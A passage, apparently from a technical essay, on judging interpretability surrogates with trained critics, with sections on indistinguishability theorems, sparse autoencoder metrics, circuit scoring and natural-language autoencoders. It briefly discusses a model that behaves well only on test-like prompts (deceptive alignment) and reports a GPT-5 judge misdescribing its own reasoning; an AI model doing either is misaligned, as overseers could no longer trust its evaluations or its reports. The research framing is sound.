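No one-word critic now has an advantage above 0.05, so the loop stops. But a critic that checked for both words could still reach an advantage of 0.15. The surrogate is a list of four corrections, and it doesn't contain the filter's actual rule, which depends on the combination of the two words. Each correction is easy to read, so requiring a readable surrogate would not have ruled this one out.

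The main reason to distrust a pass is that someone who knows which critics will judge an explanation can, in principle, write a list of patches that satisfies them all. The lemma shows only that such a list exists, though. Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan (2024), in *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, point out that learning the list from examples may be computationally hard even when the target is easy to compute. The critic faces the same difficulty, because Step 2 of the loop assumes that someone can find a successful test whenever the class contains one, and training a neural network doesn't guarantee this.

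Casacuberta and colleagues also explain that the lemma's condition is the same as multiaccuracy, a condition from research on fairness. A predictor is multiaccurate if its average prediction is correct within every group on a list. In the example, the surrogate is nearly right on average for messages with "free" and for messages without it, and the same is true for "prize". It is wrong for messages with both words because that group was not on the list.

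### What a pass does establish

Trevisan and colleagues stress that the lemma applies even to completely random functions, so a surrogate can pass while giving wrong answers on many inputs. For example, a target might answer a million yes-or-no questions from a fixed table filled in by coin tosses. A surrogate that tosses a new coin for each question is wrong half of the time. A critic that had the table would attribute every matching answer to the target and reach an advantage of 0.5. But a critic that trains on half of the questions and is tested on the other half can only guess, however large it is, because the table's answers to the two halves are independent.

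Trevisan and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result for targets that always give the same answer to the same question. Suppose a network of the same kind as the critic can learn to predict the target's answers with 95 percent accuracy. A researcher can turn this predictor into a critic by labeling an answer "target" whenever it matches the prediction. This critic labels 95 percent of the target's answers "target". If its advantage is at most 0.02, it must also label at least 93 percent of the surrogate's answers "target", which means they match the prediction. The surrogate and the target can disagree only where at least one of them differs from the prediction, which happens on at most 7 + 5 = 12 percent of inputs. In general, if the predictor's error rate is $e$ and the advantage is at most $a$, the surrogate disagrees with the target on at most a fraction $2e + a$ of inputs.

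Before trusting a pass, researchers should measure how well a network like the critic can predict the target. If it predicts well, the pass puts a useful limit on the surrogate's errors. In the coin-toss example, the predictor is wrong half the time, so the limit is 100 percent and rules nothing out. Tasks that are too hard for the critic fall between these extremes. If a small critic cannot do the target's mathematics, it may not notice that the surrogate's solutions are wrong.

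A small critic can be enough when checking an answer is much easier than producing it. *Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (Cao and Vempala, 2025) gives the example of finding values that make a logical formula true. No fast general method is known for finding them, but anyone can check a proposed solution by substituting it into the formula. If the target solves such problems and the surrogate only produces plausible-looking solutions, a simple critic could tell them apart.

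A researcher can also avoid the problem of a weak critic if both systems report the probability of each answer, by attributing every example to the system that gives it the higher probability. No critic with the same examples can do better. In the spam example, this rule reaches the full advantage of 0.15 without any training. For text, the researcher multiplies the probabilities of the successive tokens under each system and compares the products. A trained critic is still necessary when the surrogate outputs only answers, or when the critic judges activations, for which neither system reports probabilities. Otherwise, comparing probabilities directly seems to give better evidence for a pass, and it also shows how much a trained critic misses.

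### Critics larger than the surrogate

The surrogate in the lemma may contain 400 tests, each as large as a critic, so it is usually bigger than any critic it passes. A natural safeguard would be to use a critic much larger than the surrogate, and Trevisan and colleagues give some support for this. They show that for any size limit on the surrogate, there is a target for which every surrogate within the limit is detectable by a moderately larger critic with an advantage of at least 0.45. The larger critic succeeds because it can calculate the target's answers itself.

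But the safeguard does not work for every target. Dwork and Tankala (2025) prove in *Supersimulators* that every yes-or-no function has a simulator that passes critics far larger than itself, where size is the number of logic gates in a circuit. For any power $k$ and tolerance $\varepsilon$, there is a size $s$ and a simulator with at most $s$ gates that no critic with up to $s^k$ gates can detect with an advantage above $\varepsilon$. If $s$ were 1,000 for some target, with $k = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the simulator would pass critics of up to $10^{300}$ gates.

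The two results are compatible because the earlier one fixes a size limit and then picks a target that is hard for that size, while the later one fixes the target first and allows the size limit to depend on it.

The proof changes the loop only by enlarging the class of tests after each round to include every test whose size is at most the $k$-th power of the simulator's current size. Every successful test still lowers the squared error by a fixed amount, so the number of rounds is limited. Dwork and Tankala start from $h(x) = \tfrac12$, where the error is at most one quarter, and need at most $1/(3\varepsilon^2)$ rounds, or 33 for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. When the loop stops, no test in the current class succeeds, and that class includes tests far larger than the simulator.

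*Efficient and Private Property Testing via Indistinguishability* (Dwork and Tankala, 2026), which incorporates the earlier paper, puts the upper limit on $s$ for this case at about $n^{10^{300}}$, where $n$ is the number of input bits. A surrogate small enough for a person to read is very unlikely to be a supersimulator by accident. Still, the theorem shows that we cannot in general conclude that a surrogate is accurate because a much larger critic fails to tell it from the target. If the target is hard enough to approximate, the simulator passes even though no circuit of its size can compute the target accurately.

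A larger critic helps because it can calculate the surrogate's probabilities and use them. Dwork and Tankala show that a surrogate that passes all critics sufficiently larger than itself must be approximately calibrated, so that among the inputs to which it gives "yes" a probability of 0.7, the target answers "yes" about 70 percent of the time. The four-patch surrogate would fail this check, since it gives messages with exactly one of the words a probability of 0.45 and the filter marks only 30 percent of them. The coin-tossing surrogate would pass, because the target answers "yes" to about half of the questions. Calibration is therefore an improvement, but it does not make the surrogate accurate on individual inputs.

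### From yes-or-no answers to text

Language models have far more than two possible outputs. *Generalized and Unified Equivalences between Hardness and Pseudoentropy* (Hu and Vadhan, 2025) extends the lemma to larger sets of outputs and to critics that also see the simulator's probabilities. The simulator's size grows polynomially with the number of possible outputs, which is manageable for a single token from a vocabulary of 50,000 but not for a text of 500 tokens, which has $50{,}000^{500}$ possibilities.

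Cao and Vempala avoid this problem by limiting the critic to a window. The critic sees the beginning of a real document and then $k$ tokens, which are either the document's own continuation or one written by a model. If a critic has an advantage of $\alpha$, they use it to correct the model, much as in the loop above. The correction divides the text into blocks of $k$ tokens. It multiplies the probability of each continuation that the critic considers model-written by $e^{-\alpha}$, which is a cut of about 11 percent for $\alpha = 0.12$, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one. This lowers the model's average next-token loss by at least

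$$\frac{\alpha^2}{4k}$$

nats per token. For $\alpha = 0.12$ and $k = 50$, the guaranteed gain is only 0.00007 nats, so a model can have an almost perfect loss and still be detectable.

Conversely, if a slightly larger model cannot lower the loss by even that much, no critic of the kind considered can have an advantage of $\alpha$, since its correction would have lowered the loss. Cao and Vempala conclude that minimizing next-token loss is enough to produce a model that passes every critic up to a given size, even if training never involves a critic. The required model size grows polynomially in $k$, the critic's size and $1/\varepsilon$, and does not depend on the length of the document.

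If the documents come from the target model, the theorem describes a surrogate trained to imitate the target's text. It does not require the surrogate to be readable or to share the target's internal steps. The result is idealized, however, because it concerns recurrent networks, which read text one token at a time and carry a memory forward, and assumes that training finds the lowest loss for a given size. The bound on running time is exponential in $k$, because the construction goes through every possible continuation of $k$ tokens.

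### Information that is present but unread

When the critic finds nothing, either the two systems' outputs are practically the same or they differ in a way that the critic did not use. *Beyond pass or fail* (Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues, 2026) separates these possibilities in a version of the Turing test. It uses "encoding" for the information in the text and "readout" for a judge's use of that information.

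The judges read a short story about deception, irony or a misunderstanding, followed by two answers to a question about it, one written by a person and the other by a GPT model. The researchers kept only correct answers, so judges could not identify the AI's answer by looking for mistakes. In half of the trials, judges had to pick the AI's answer, and in the other half, the human's. Each of the 3,824 human participants made one judgment, and GPT-4 and GPT-5 judged the same pairs.

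The measure is $d'$, which is 0 for guessing and negative for a judge who is wrong more often than right. A perfect judge would score about 2.56, given the number of judgments per pair and the correction that Zhao and colleagues used.

| Judge | Source of the AI answers | $d'$, asked for the AI answer | $d'$, asked for the human answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | GPT-4 | 1.36 | 1.10 |
| GPT-4 | GPT-4 | 0.79 | −1.11 |
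| People | GPT-5 | 0.77 | 0.27 |
| GPT-5 | GPT-5 | 2.09 | 2.01 |

When people had to tell a human's answer from GPT-5's, they did only slightly better than chance. If they had been the only critics, GPT-5 would have come close to passing. But a simple classifier using twelve features, such as length, punctuation and typing errors, identified the human answer in 92.5 percent of pairs, compared with 98.3 percent when the other answer was GPT-4's. GPT-5's answers were somewhat more like human ones than GPT-4's were, but most of the information that distinguished them was still in the text, and people were not using it.

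This seems to be partly because judges relied on an outdated clue. In the first experiment, GPT-4 wrote longer answers than people did, and judges successfully used length to tell them apart. GPT-5's answers no longer differed much in length, but judges still relied heavily on it and made little use of punctuation and typing errors, which were now more informative. When the task was to find the AI's answer, people did better the more often they used chatbots. A critic trained on one surrogate could likewise rely on outdated clues when judging the next, so researchers should train a new critic for each surrogate.

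GPT-4 scored −1.11 because it detected a difference but matched it to the wrong source, choosing longer answers when it had to find the human one. Reversing its choices would have made it about as good as the people. Accuracy well below one half is therefore evidence of a difference, and researchers who use a language model as the critic should not count it as a pass.

GPT-5 was a good judge but explained its judgments inaccurately. It reported treating detail, readability and an analytical tone as signs of AI, but its choices showed the opposite pattern for all three. Fitting a model to the critic's choices, as Zhao and colleagues did, is therefore a safer way to learn which differences identify a surrogate than asking the critic.

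The classifier is another critic, so it cannot show that information is absent. Zhao and colleagues chose its features partly from the judges' own explanations, so it could miss a difference that nobody had noticed. A score of 50 percent would have shown only that these twelve features carry no usable information in the combination it tested.

Researchers who have only a trained critic can check whether it would find a fault of a known size. They could change 1 percent of the target's answers and train a critic by the same recipe to distinguish the altered answers from the originals. If that critic fails, a low score for the surrogate does not rule out a similar fault. If it succeeds, a low score is stronger evidence, but only against faults that resemble the planted one.

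### The same behavior from a different mechanism

If the surrogate passes even with the best possible critic, the explanation is complete within its scope, but it may still be wrong about the mechanism, like the $B$-only explanation of the two-route network.

When a claim is about mechanism, researchers use the critic's score as a proxy for what they want to know. Barez and colleagues list "the proxy fidelity problem" among the open problems of mechanistic interpretability. Here, the problem is that a surrogate can get a better score without getting any closer to the target's internal steps.

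Someone who only wants to forecast the target's answers within the scope can ignore the mechanism, but someone who wants to edit the model or predict what it will do in new situations needs to understand it. For example, one model might behave well everywhere and another only when the prompt looks like a test. The two could give identical answers on test prompts, and in that case a surrogate of the first would pass as an explanation of the second. Barez and colleagues similarly argue that mechanisms are worth studying because safety measures based on behavior are not robust to failures such as deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims but does not.

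### How far interventions help

A critic can also test more than ordinary behavior. If researchers identify which parts of the surrogate correspond to which parts of the target, the critic can change corresponding parts in both and compare the results. A surrogate with a different mechanism should then respond differently. This works in simple cases. Forcing node $A$ to 1 immediately reveals the flaw in the $B$-only explanation, and adversarial removals revealed parts missing from the explanation of why a language model predicts "her".

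However, interventions introduce their own errors. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the usual scores for circuits can rank the worse of two circuits higher. They started from published circuits and made alternatives of the same size by swapping some parts for others. To score a circuit, they ablated the rest of the network, using resampling, average activations or zeros, and measured the KL divergence from the intact model's output. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit's answer agreed with the intact model's. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit that agreed less often got the better score.

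The table gives the share of misranked pairs among the altered circuits. The figure in brackets is the average loss in agreement, in percentage points, from following the score in those pairs. The acronym task is to predict the letters of an acronym.

| Task | Resampling | Average activations | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 6.1% (2.8) | 24.7% (6.3) | 19.5% (15.0) |
| Greater-than | 4.4% (1.2) | 6.2% (1.1) | 53.4% (25.5) |
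| Docstring | 5.6% (1.5) | 12.7% (3.6) | 18.6% (5.5) |
| Acronym | 7.8% (4.0) | 20.2% (15.7) | 33.8% (25.5) |

With zeros, the score for greater-than circuits was no better than chance at picking the better circuit, and its mistakes were large. Geng and colleagues also used small models whose true mechanism is known. In one, again with zeros, the score ranked an altered circuit above the true one in 71.7 percent of comparisons, and the higher-ranked circuit agreed with the model 61 percentage points less often.

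They attribute this to what they call context distortion. The parts that remain in the circuit receive inputs unlike those in the intact network, so a circuit can score well because it works well with the replacements, even if it is no closer to the real mechanism. To test this, they selected 100 persistent misrankings and restored some of the intact model's signals, which reversed 96 of them. This is good evidence that distortion causes many such errors, but the 100 cases were not a random sample, so the test does not show what share of all misrankings distortion causes.

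The results for resampling are less clear. The measure of agreement also replaces outside signals with activations from other prompts, so with resampling the two measures differ only in their prompts and in what they compare. Two almost equally good circuits can easily swap ranks under those conditions, and the average losses are only one to four points. But resampling scores misranked more pairs, 13.2 to 24.4 percent, among circuits that four automated search methods had found. For a critic that intervenes, activations from real prompts are clearly a better choice than zeros. If a surrogate passes with one kind of replacement and fails with another, researchers should report both results.

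Another limit remains even with better replacements. Trevisan and colleagues state the regularity lemma for any finite set of inputs, so an "input" can be a prompt together with an intervention, such as forcing node $A$ to 1. The surrogate must then predict what the target would output after that intervention. For any limited class of critics, the same loop can build a list of at most $1/\varepsilon^2$ patches that passes on these questions too, without having a node $A$.

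Researchers can exclude such a list by requiring the surrogate to carry out each intervention on its own corresponding part and then calculate its output by its usual rules. A surrogate that matches the target under every combination of these interventions has the same structure at that level of detail. But a transcoder that replaces a whole layer, for example, could pass the test if the critic only changed the layer's inputs and outputs, even if it calculates those outputs in a completely different way from the original layer.

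## Comparison with reconstruction and downstream-loss metrics for sparse dictionaries

Researchers usually test sparse autoencoders and transcoders by measuring how far the rebuilt activations are from the originals, and how much worse the model predicts text when it runs on the rebuilt ones. They rarely train a critic. Both measurements are quick and need no second network, so a critic is worth the extra work only if it finds faults that these measurements miss.

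### The standard metrics

Write $x$ for an activation, $\hat{x}$ for the substitute's version of it and $\bar{x}$ for the average activation. The fraction of variance unexplained is

$$\mathrm{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}.$$

The fraction of variance unexplained is 0 for a perfect reconstruction of the target $x$ and 1 for a substitute that always outputs the average of $x$. Many papers report one minus this number, called variance explained. For a transcoder, $x$ is the output of the layer it imitates. Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026), in *DifFRACT*, trained transcoders and sparse autoencoders of identical design to produce the same layer outputs in an image generator. The transcoders matched or slightly beat the autoencoders when both used a similar number of active features.

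The other common metric is the increase in the model's loss. Researchers run the model on ordinary text, replace the activations at one layer with the dictionary's reconstructions, and subtract the original loss from the new one. The loss is the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the actual next token, so an increase of 0.1 nats multiplies the perplexity by $e^{0.1}$, about 1.11.

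Since an increase in nats is hard to judge by itself, many papers compare it with the damage from setting the layer's output to zero:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{substitute}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

This ratio can make a poor substitute look good. Suppose the loss is 3.0 for the original model, 12.0 with the layer zeroed and 3.3 with the substitute. The substitute recovers 8.7 of the 9.0 nats, or 97 percent, but raises the model's perplexity by 35 percent. The ratio is high because zeroing the layer makes the model worse than a uniform guess among 50,000 tokens, which would have a loss of 10.8. If the layer's output were replaced with its average instead, giving a loss of 4.5, the same substitute would recover only 80 percent. The zeroed layer is a null surrogate, and the critic's normalized score depends on its null surrogate in the same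 way.

Pretraining compute recovered does not use the zeroed layer as a baseline. Researchers estimate how much compute a normally trained model would need to reach the substitute's loss, then divide by the compute used to train the original. In 2024, OpenAI researchers reported a figure of 10 percent for an autoencoder with 16 million latents (dictionary features) on GPT-4. This is much lower than a typical figure for loss recovered because large increases in compute reduce loss only slightly. If every tenfold increase in compute lowered the loss by 0.3 nats, the substitute in the example would recover 97 percent of the loss but 10 percent of the compute. The 27 percent of training mentioned earlier for adversarial parameter decomposition is a similar measure. Neither figure means that the altered model behaves like a smaller or less trained one, since two models can have the same loss and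 make different mistakes.

A surrogate can change the model's predictions without changing its loss. Suppose the target gives the actual next word a probability of 0.5 in two places, and the surrogate gives it 0.25 in one place and 1.0 in the other. The average loss is $\ln 2$ for both. If only two words are possible in each place, the total variation distances are 0.25 and 0.5, so a critic that sees the preceding text can have an advantage of 0.375, the average of the two. Measuring the KL divergence from the original predictions also prevents this cancellation, because the divergence is never negative in any place. If the target generates the test text, the expected increase in loss equals the KL divergence.

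### Huge activations that dominate the variance

Squared error gives most weight to whatever varies most. In many language models this is a small set of "massive activations", huge values that early layers write at a few positions in the text. Later layers use these positions as attention sinks, which receive attention when no other position is relevant. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that in ten models, 70 to 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers lies along a single direction, the first principal component.

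If that direction's share of the variance is $w_1$, the overall error splits into two parts:

$$\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{first}} + (1-w_1)\,\mathrm{FVU}_{\text{rest}}.$$

Autoencoders reconstruct the dominant direction almost perfectly, so the reported error is close to $(1-w_1)$ times the error in the other directions. With $w_1 = 0.99$, an autoencoder that misses 40 percent of the remaining variance still explains 99.6 percent of the total. Delisle and Tan's autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but missed 33.0 percent of the variance outside the dominant direction.

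Some published dictionaries have this problem too. The error outside the dominant direction was typically 2.1 times the total error for Gemma Scope 2 and 98.8 times for Qwen Scope, but 1.02 to 1.05 times for the original Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. Preprocessing explains much of the difference. OpenAI's dictionaries rescale each activation before encoding it, and for one of them the ratio was 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 on the originals. Qwen Scope was trained without extreme activations. When Delisle and Tan also left out the most extreme 0.8 percent, its ratio fell to about 1.03.

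Massive activations also distort another popular measure, the increase in loss when researchers delete a single feature. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 features that mattered most by this measure had no match in a second autoencoder that differed only in its random seed, compared with about 27 of 50 features picked at random. An autoencoder can build the dominant direction out of many different sets of features whose other components cancel. Deleting one feature from such a set breaks the cancellation and raises the loss, even though the feature arose by chance during training.

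The remedy is to remove the dominant direction before training and add it back to the output afterwards. Autoencoders trained this way left up to 33.9 percent less of the other variance unexplained and raised the model's loss by up to 44 percent less, so the errors that the usual metric hid were affecting the model's predictions. An alternative is to rescale all directions to similar variance. On Qwen-2.5-7B, this reduced the error outside the dominant direction by 39.4 percent but raised the total error to 2.4 times its usual value, so whether it counts as an improvement depends on which version of the metric is used.

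In principle, a critic that sees activations avoids this problem. Reversibly rescaling the data does not change total variation distance, so an error in a low-variance direction counts as much as an equally detectable error in a high-variance direction. In practice, neural networks train poorly on inputs with very different scales, so researchers should still rescale the activations before training a critic.

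### Partly random dictionaries

A dictionary can explain most of the variance in activations while missing most of the features that generated them, although people often take good reconstruction as a sign that it contains the features the model uses. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, showed this with artificial activations whose true features they knew. Each activation had 100 numbers and was a sum of about 20 features from a list of 3,200. They trained four kinds of autoencoder with the correct dictionary size and number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, all four explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

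The true features of a real model are unknown, so for Gemma-2-2B the researchers built dictionaries with limited training and compared their scores with those of ordinary ones. The "frozen" version keeps every feature at its random starting direction. The "soft-frozen" version lets each direction move, but its cosine similarity to the starting direction must stay at or above 0.8.

| Measure | Fully trained | Soft-frozen |
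|---|---|---|
| Variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of automatic feature descriptions | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Predicting a concept from one feature | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Editing one fact without changing others | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft-frozen results alone do not justify Korznikov and colleagues' conclusion that these metrics cannot certify that a dictionary is meaningful. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees, and at that angle the part that training added is 0.6 times as long as the full direction.

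Dictionaries with fully frozen directions did much worse, explaining at most about 58 percent of the variance. Variance explained also separated trained dictionaries from restricted ones better than the other measures did. The trained dictionary was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, against 21 for predicting concepts and 20 for editing facts.

The artificial data are stronger evidence, because the autoencoders reconstructed them well but still learned the wrong features. A critic would not solve this problem, because it also evaluates only the dictionary's output.

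### How stable the scores are

A metric is of little use if it varies more between training runs than between designs. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) audited SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. In one part of the audit, Chanin compared four autoencoders of clearly different designs at many checkpoints during training and, for each metric, divided the spread between designs by the random variation between checkpoints.

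| Metric | Spread between designs ÷ variation between checkpoints |
|---|---|
| Mean squared error, variance explained | 14.2 |
| KL divergence | 10.4 |
| Loss after substitution | 8.4 |
| Predicting concepts from a few features (113 tasks) | 5.4–6.6 |
| Accuracy of automatic feature descriptions | 1.8 |

The reconstruction and loss metrics were the most stable, but the loss metrics were less reliable in a harder comparison. Chanin trained four nearly identical autoencoder variants from three random seeds each. The choice of variant accounted for 39 percent of the variation in squared error, but only 16 percent of the variation in loss and 12 percent in KL divergence. Chanin treats anything above 20 percent as reliable and 10 to 20 percent as weak evidence. If someone chooses between similar autoencoders by their effect on the model's loss, the result could easily depend on the random seed.

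A metric can be stable without being valid, as Chanin points out, because an arbitrary but repeatable calculation would also be stable. Two of the tests also failed on validity. In one, researchers delete features to remove a bias from a classifier. On that test, a perfect dictionary, built from the true features of artificial data, scored below 11 of 35 trained dictionaries.

Another of Chanin's checks shows why tests of output are still necessary. Chanin shuffled a dictionary's output directions, so that each feature activated on its usual inputs but wrote another feature's direction. Scores barely changed on three of the six tests, including the one for automatic descriptions, where the score stayed at 0.790. The shuffled dictionary can no longer rebuild activations, so squared error, loss or a critic would expose the fault.

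### Reconstructing a layer and replacing it

A substitute for a layer can reproduce the layer's output less accurately and still better preserve the model's predictions. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, compared transcoders with a much simpler substitute, which keeps only the layer's most active neurons at each position, about 50 of them, and sets the rest to zero. On Gemma 3 4B this worked badly at first, with a fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) above 1. After they trained a single linear map to correct the output, the KL divergence from the original model's predictions fell below that of the transcoders, although the FVU remained much higher. Adding further terms to the correction lowered the FVU without improving the KL divergence.

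Some of what transcoders reconstruct therefore seems not to affect the model's predictions. The comparison somewhat favors the neurons, because the linear map was trained on KL divergence as well as FVU, while transcoders are usually trained on reconstruction alone. The result also depends on how replacement is measured. When Shabalin and Piotrowski traced how features influence an output, they found that at practical levels of sparsity, the Gemma Scope transcoders left less of the influence unexplained than the neurons did.

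They also compared how the layer and a transcoder respond to small changes in their input. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the transcoder scored about 0.3. Nearly all of that score came from features that closely matched a single neuron, and the other features alone scored only about 0.05. A transcoder can therefore approximate a layer's outputs on ordinary text while responding quite differently to small changes in the input. A critic that can change the layer's input could detect this difference, but a passive critic might not.

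Given these results, a critic given the layer's output will probably penalize the pruned neurons for differences that don't affect the model's predictions. To test a claim about the model's behavior, researchers should give the critic the final predictions instead. As with the repaired cross-layer transcoders, they also need to leave out any correction copied from the original run, such as the errors that Mazur and colleagues add back when tracing a computation.

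### Errors that follow a pattern

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, found that autoencoders' errors are far from random. A critic might therefore learn more from them than from faint random noise. The researchers fitted linear formulas that predict the errors of published autoencoders for Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 from the original activations. The formulas typically explained 70 to 95 percent of the variation in the size of the error and, depending on the autoencoder, 15 to 72 percent of the variation in the error itself, including its direction. Larger and smaller autoencoders mostly reconstructed the same tokens poorly.

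A linear error suggests that the autoencoder consistently loses part of the signal in certain directions. Suppose activations in one direction follow a bell curve and the autoencoder halves them. The reconstructions then vary half as much as the activations, and a critic that labels small values as reconstructions has an advantage of about 0.32. With ten such independent directions, the best possible advantage is about 0.87.

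But an error can be predictable and still undetectable from activations alone. If the original values followed a bell curve centered on zero and the autoencoder reversed the sign of each one, the error would always be twice the original value, yet the reconstructions would have the same distribution as the originals. To detect the error, a critic would also need to see the input text. The 2024 finding is still a good reason to expect that a critic will find something, although it does not show how much.

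Researchers have also disagreed about how harmful these errors are. Engels and colleagues describe earlier work in which reconstructions raised the model's loss more than random changes of the same size. Later studies found that this difference disappears if the random changes point from one real activation toward another. The original comparison may therefore have shown mainly that models tolerate changes in directions they do not use.

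### A realistic substitute that explains nothing

The clearest case of a substitute that scores well without explaining anything comes from a generative model of activations. Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, trained networks to produce activations like those in the middle layer of two Llama models. They call such a network a Generative Latent Prior. It is a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. In training, it receives a real activation $x$ mixed with random noise $\epsilon$,

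$$z_t = (1-t)\,x + t\,\epsilon,$$

and learns to predict the difference $\epsilon - x$, which shows which way to move to remove the noise. To generate a new activation, the network starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. Training used a billion activations from web text.

To judge the results, Luo and colleagues calculated the Fréchet distance between 50,000 generated activations and 50,000 real ones. If the two samples have means $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ and covariances $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$, the distance is

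$$\|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\big).$$

| What they compared with real activations | Llama-1B | Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder reconstructions | 1.99 | 6.91 |
| Generated activations (largest network) | 0.53 | 5.93 |
| Other real activations | 0.22 | 2.60 |

The last row is a noise floor, since two finite samples of real activations never match exactly. The autoencoder had an advantage because it only had to reconstruct real activations, but the generated activations were still closer to the real ones. The gap was large on Llama-1B, where even the smallest generator reached a distance of 0.68, and modest on Llama-8B. Luo and colleagues call the Llama-8B samples "near-indistinguishable" from real activations, partly because the two overlap in a plot of the two directions of greatest variation. But their distance is more than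 twice the noise floor, so the difference is detectable even with this simple test.

The Fréchet distance is also a weak critic. It is a fixed formula that uses only means and covariances, so it misses any difference that leaves these unchanged. Suppose a number in the real activations is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and its substitute is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The distance is zero, but a trained critic could tell the two apart almost every time.

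In a separate test, Luo and colleagues measured the effect on the model's loss. They mixed each real activation with an equal weight of noise, used the network to remove the noise in 20 steps, and put the result back into Llama-8B. They started from real activations because activations generated from pure noise would be unrelated to the text the model is reading. The loss rose by 0.051 nats, compared with 0.198 for the sparse autoencoder. These are increases in perplexity of about 5 and 22 percent.

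The generator is the better substitute by both metrics, but replacing an activation with a cleaned-up copy does not explain what the activation represents. The generator has no short list of active features to read, and the largest one for Llama-1B has 3.3 billion parameters, more than Llama-1B itself. The loss comparison is also uneven, because a half-noisy copy keeps information about every part of the activation, while the autoencoder must pass everything through a few features. A critic would probably also rate the generator higher, at least if it judged only activations, so critics may share this weakness with the older metrics.

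The generator may still be useful for building explanations. Luo and colleagues tested how well a single number could predict each of 113 concepts, such as whether a text is about baseball. For Llama-8B, the generator's best internal units scored 0.87 on average, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.82 for the model's own neurons and 0.76 for the autoencoder's features. An explanation built from those units would need its own completeness test, because the loss figure above is for the whole generator.

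### Text that identifies an activation without explaining it

Natural-language autoencoders, which Anthropic researchers introduced in 2026, produce readable output but do not solve the problem either. They replace the list of features with a few phrases of English. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns an activation into text, and another, the reconstructor, turns the text back into an activation. The two are trained together to make the reconstructed activation match the original. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) reports that the versions for three Claude models explain about 60 to 80 percent of the variance in the activations.

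Šekrst and Geld argue that this reconstruction score shows only that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, not that the text is true. Suppose the verbalizer writes "a recipe for soup" whenever the model is reading a legal contract, and never otherwise. The reconstructor can learn that this phrase means a contract and rebuild the activation correctly. The false description would then score as high as an accurate one, as it would with a critic that compared the rebuilt activations with the originals.

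Two features of the training make such codes less likely. Both networks first learn from Claude-written summaries of the preceding text, and a penalty then keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style of those summaries. Šekrst and Geld note that these measures keep the text fluent but do not ensure that it is accurate.

The developers also used interventions to check the descriptions. In one case, they took a description of the model planning to end a line of verse with "rabbit" and changed the word to "mouse". They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the model's activations. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half of the time. This is better evidence than the reconstruction score, because a description with no connection to the model's plans would be unlikely to have this effect. Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation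 influences the output, but doubt that such tests justify calling it a belief or a plan. Another useful check would be whether a reader that did not train with the verbalizer, and so would not have learned any private code, can use the text to predict what the model does next.

### Faults that only one method reveals

The main benefit of FVU over a critic that sees only activations is that FVU compares each substitute activation with the real one for the same prompt. Suppose a substitute replaces each prompt's activation with the real activation from another, randomly chosen prompt. The critic's advantage is 0 unless it also sees the prompts, but the FVU is 2, because the squared difference between two independent draws is on average twice the variance.

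FVU also responds to rare but enormous errors. Suppose a substitute omits the massive activations, which occur at 0.8 percent of positions, and copies everything else perfectly. A critic that judges one activation at a time can have an advantage of at most 0.008. But the FVU would be close to 1 if those activations held nearly all the variance, and the loss would probably rise sharply because the model depends on them.

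The increase in loss is similarly sensitive to rare errors in the final predictions. If the target is almost certain of the next word and the surrogate gives that word a probability of $e^{-20}$ at one position in 1,000, the average loss rises by 0.02 nats. A test on 10,000 tokens would include about ten of these failures, each with a loss about 20 nats higher than the target's. The total variation distance per token is 0.001, and an accuracy test would need about six million examples to detect a difference that small with 80 percent power. A critic that compares the two systems' probabilities directly would detect the failures as easily as a loss measurement does.

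A critic is better at detecting small, consistent errors than the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). If a substitute shifts activations by a tiny constant along a direction in which real activations hardly vary, the FVU barely changes, but a critic can learn to recognize the shift.

The critic has its clearest advantage over the loss on text that the surrogate generates. A loss test supplies the real text as context at every position, so the surrogate never has to continue from its own mistakes. A surrogate that starts repeating itself after generating 200 tokens could have a nearly normal loss on real text, but a critic that reads whole outputs would notice the repetition at once.

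## Comparison with causal scrubbing and circuit tests

Reconstruction error and loss measure how well a substitute works, but an explanation often includes claims about what each part of the network does. Causal scrubbing, which Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues developed at Redwood Research (*Causal Scrubbing*, 2022), tests those claims. The method assumes that an explanation implies which activations are interchangeable. For example, if a part of the network only records whether some number is above 3, according to the explanation, then its activation on one input with a number above 3 should work just as well for any other such input.

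### The algorithm

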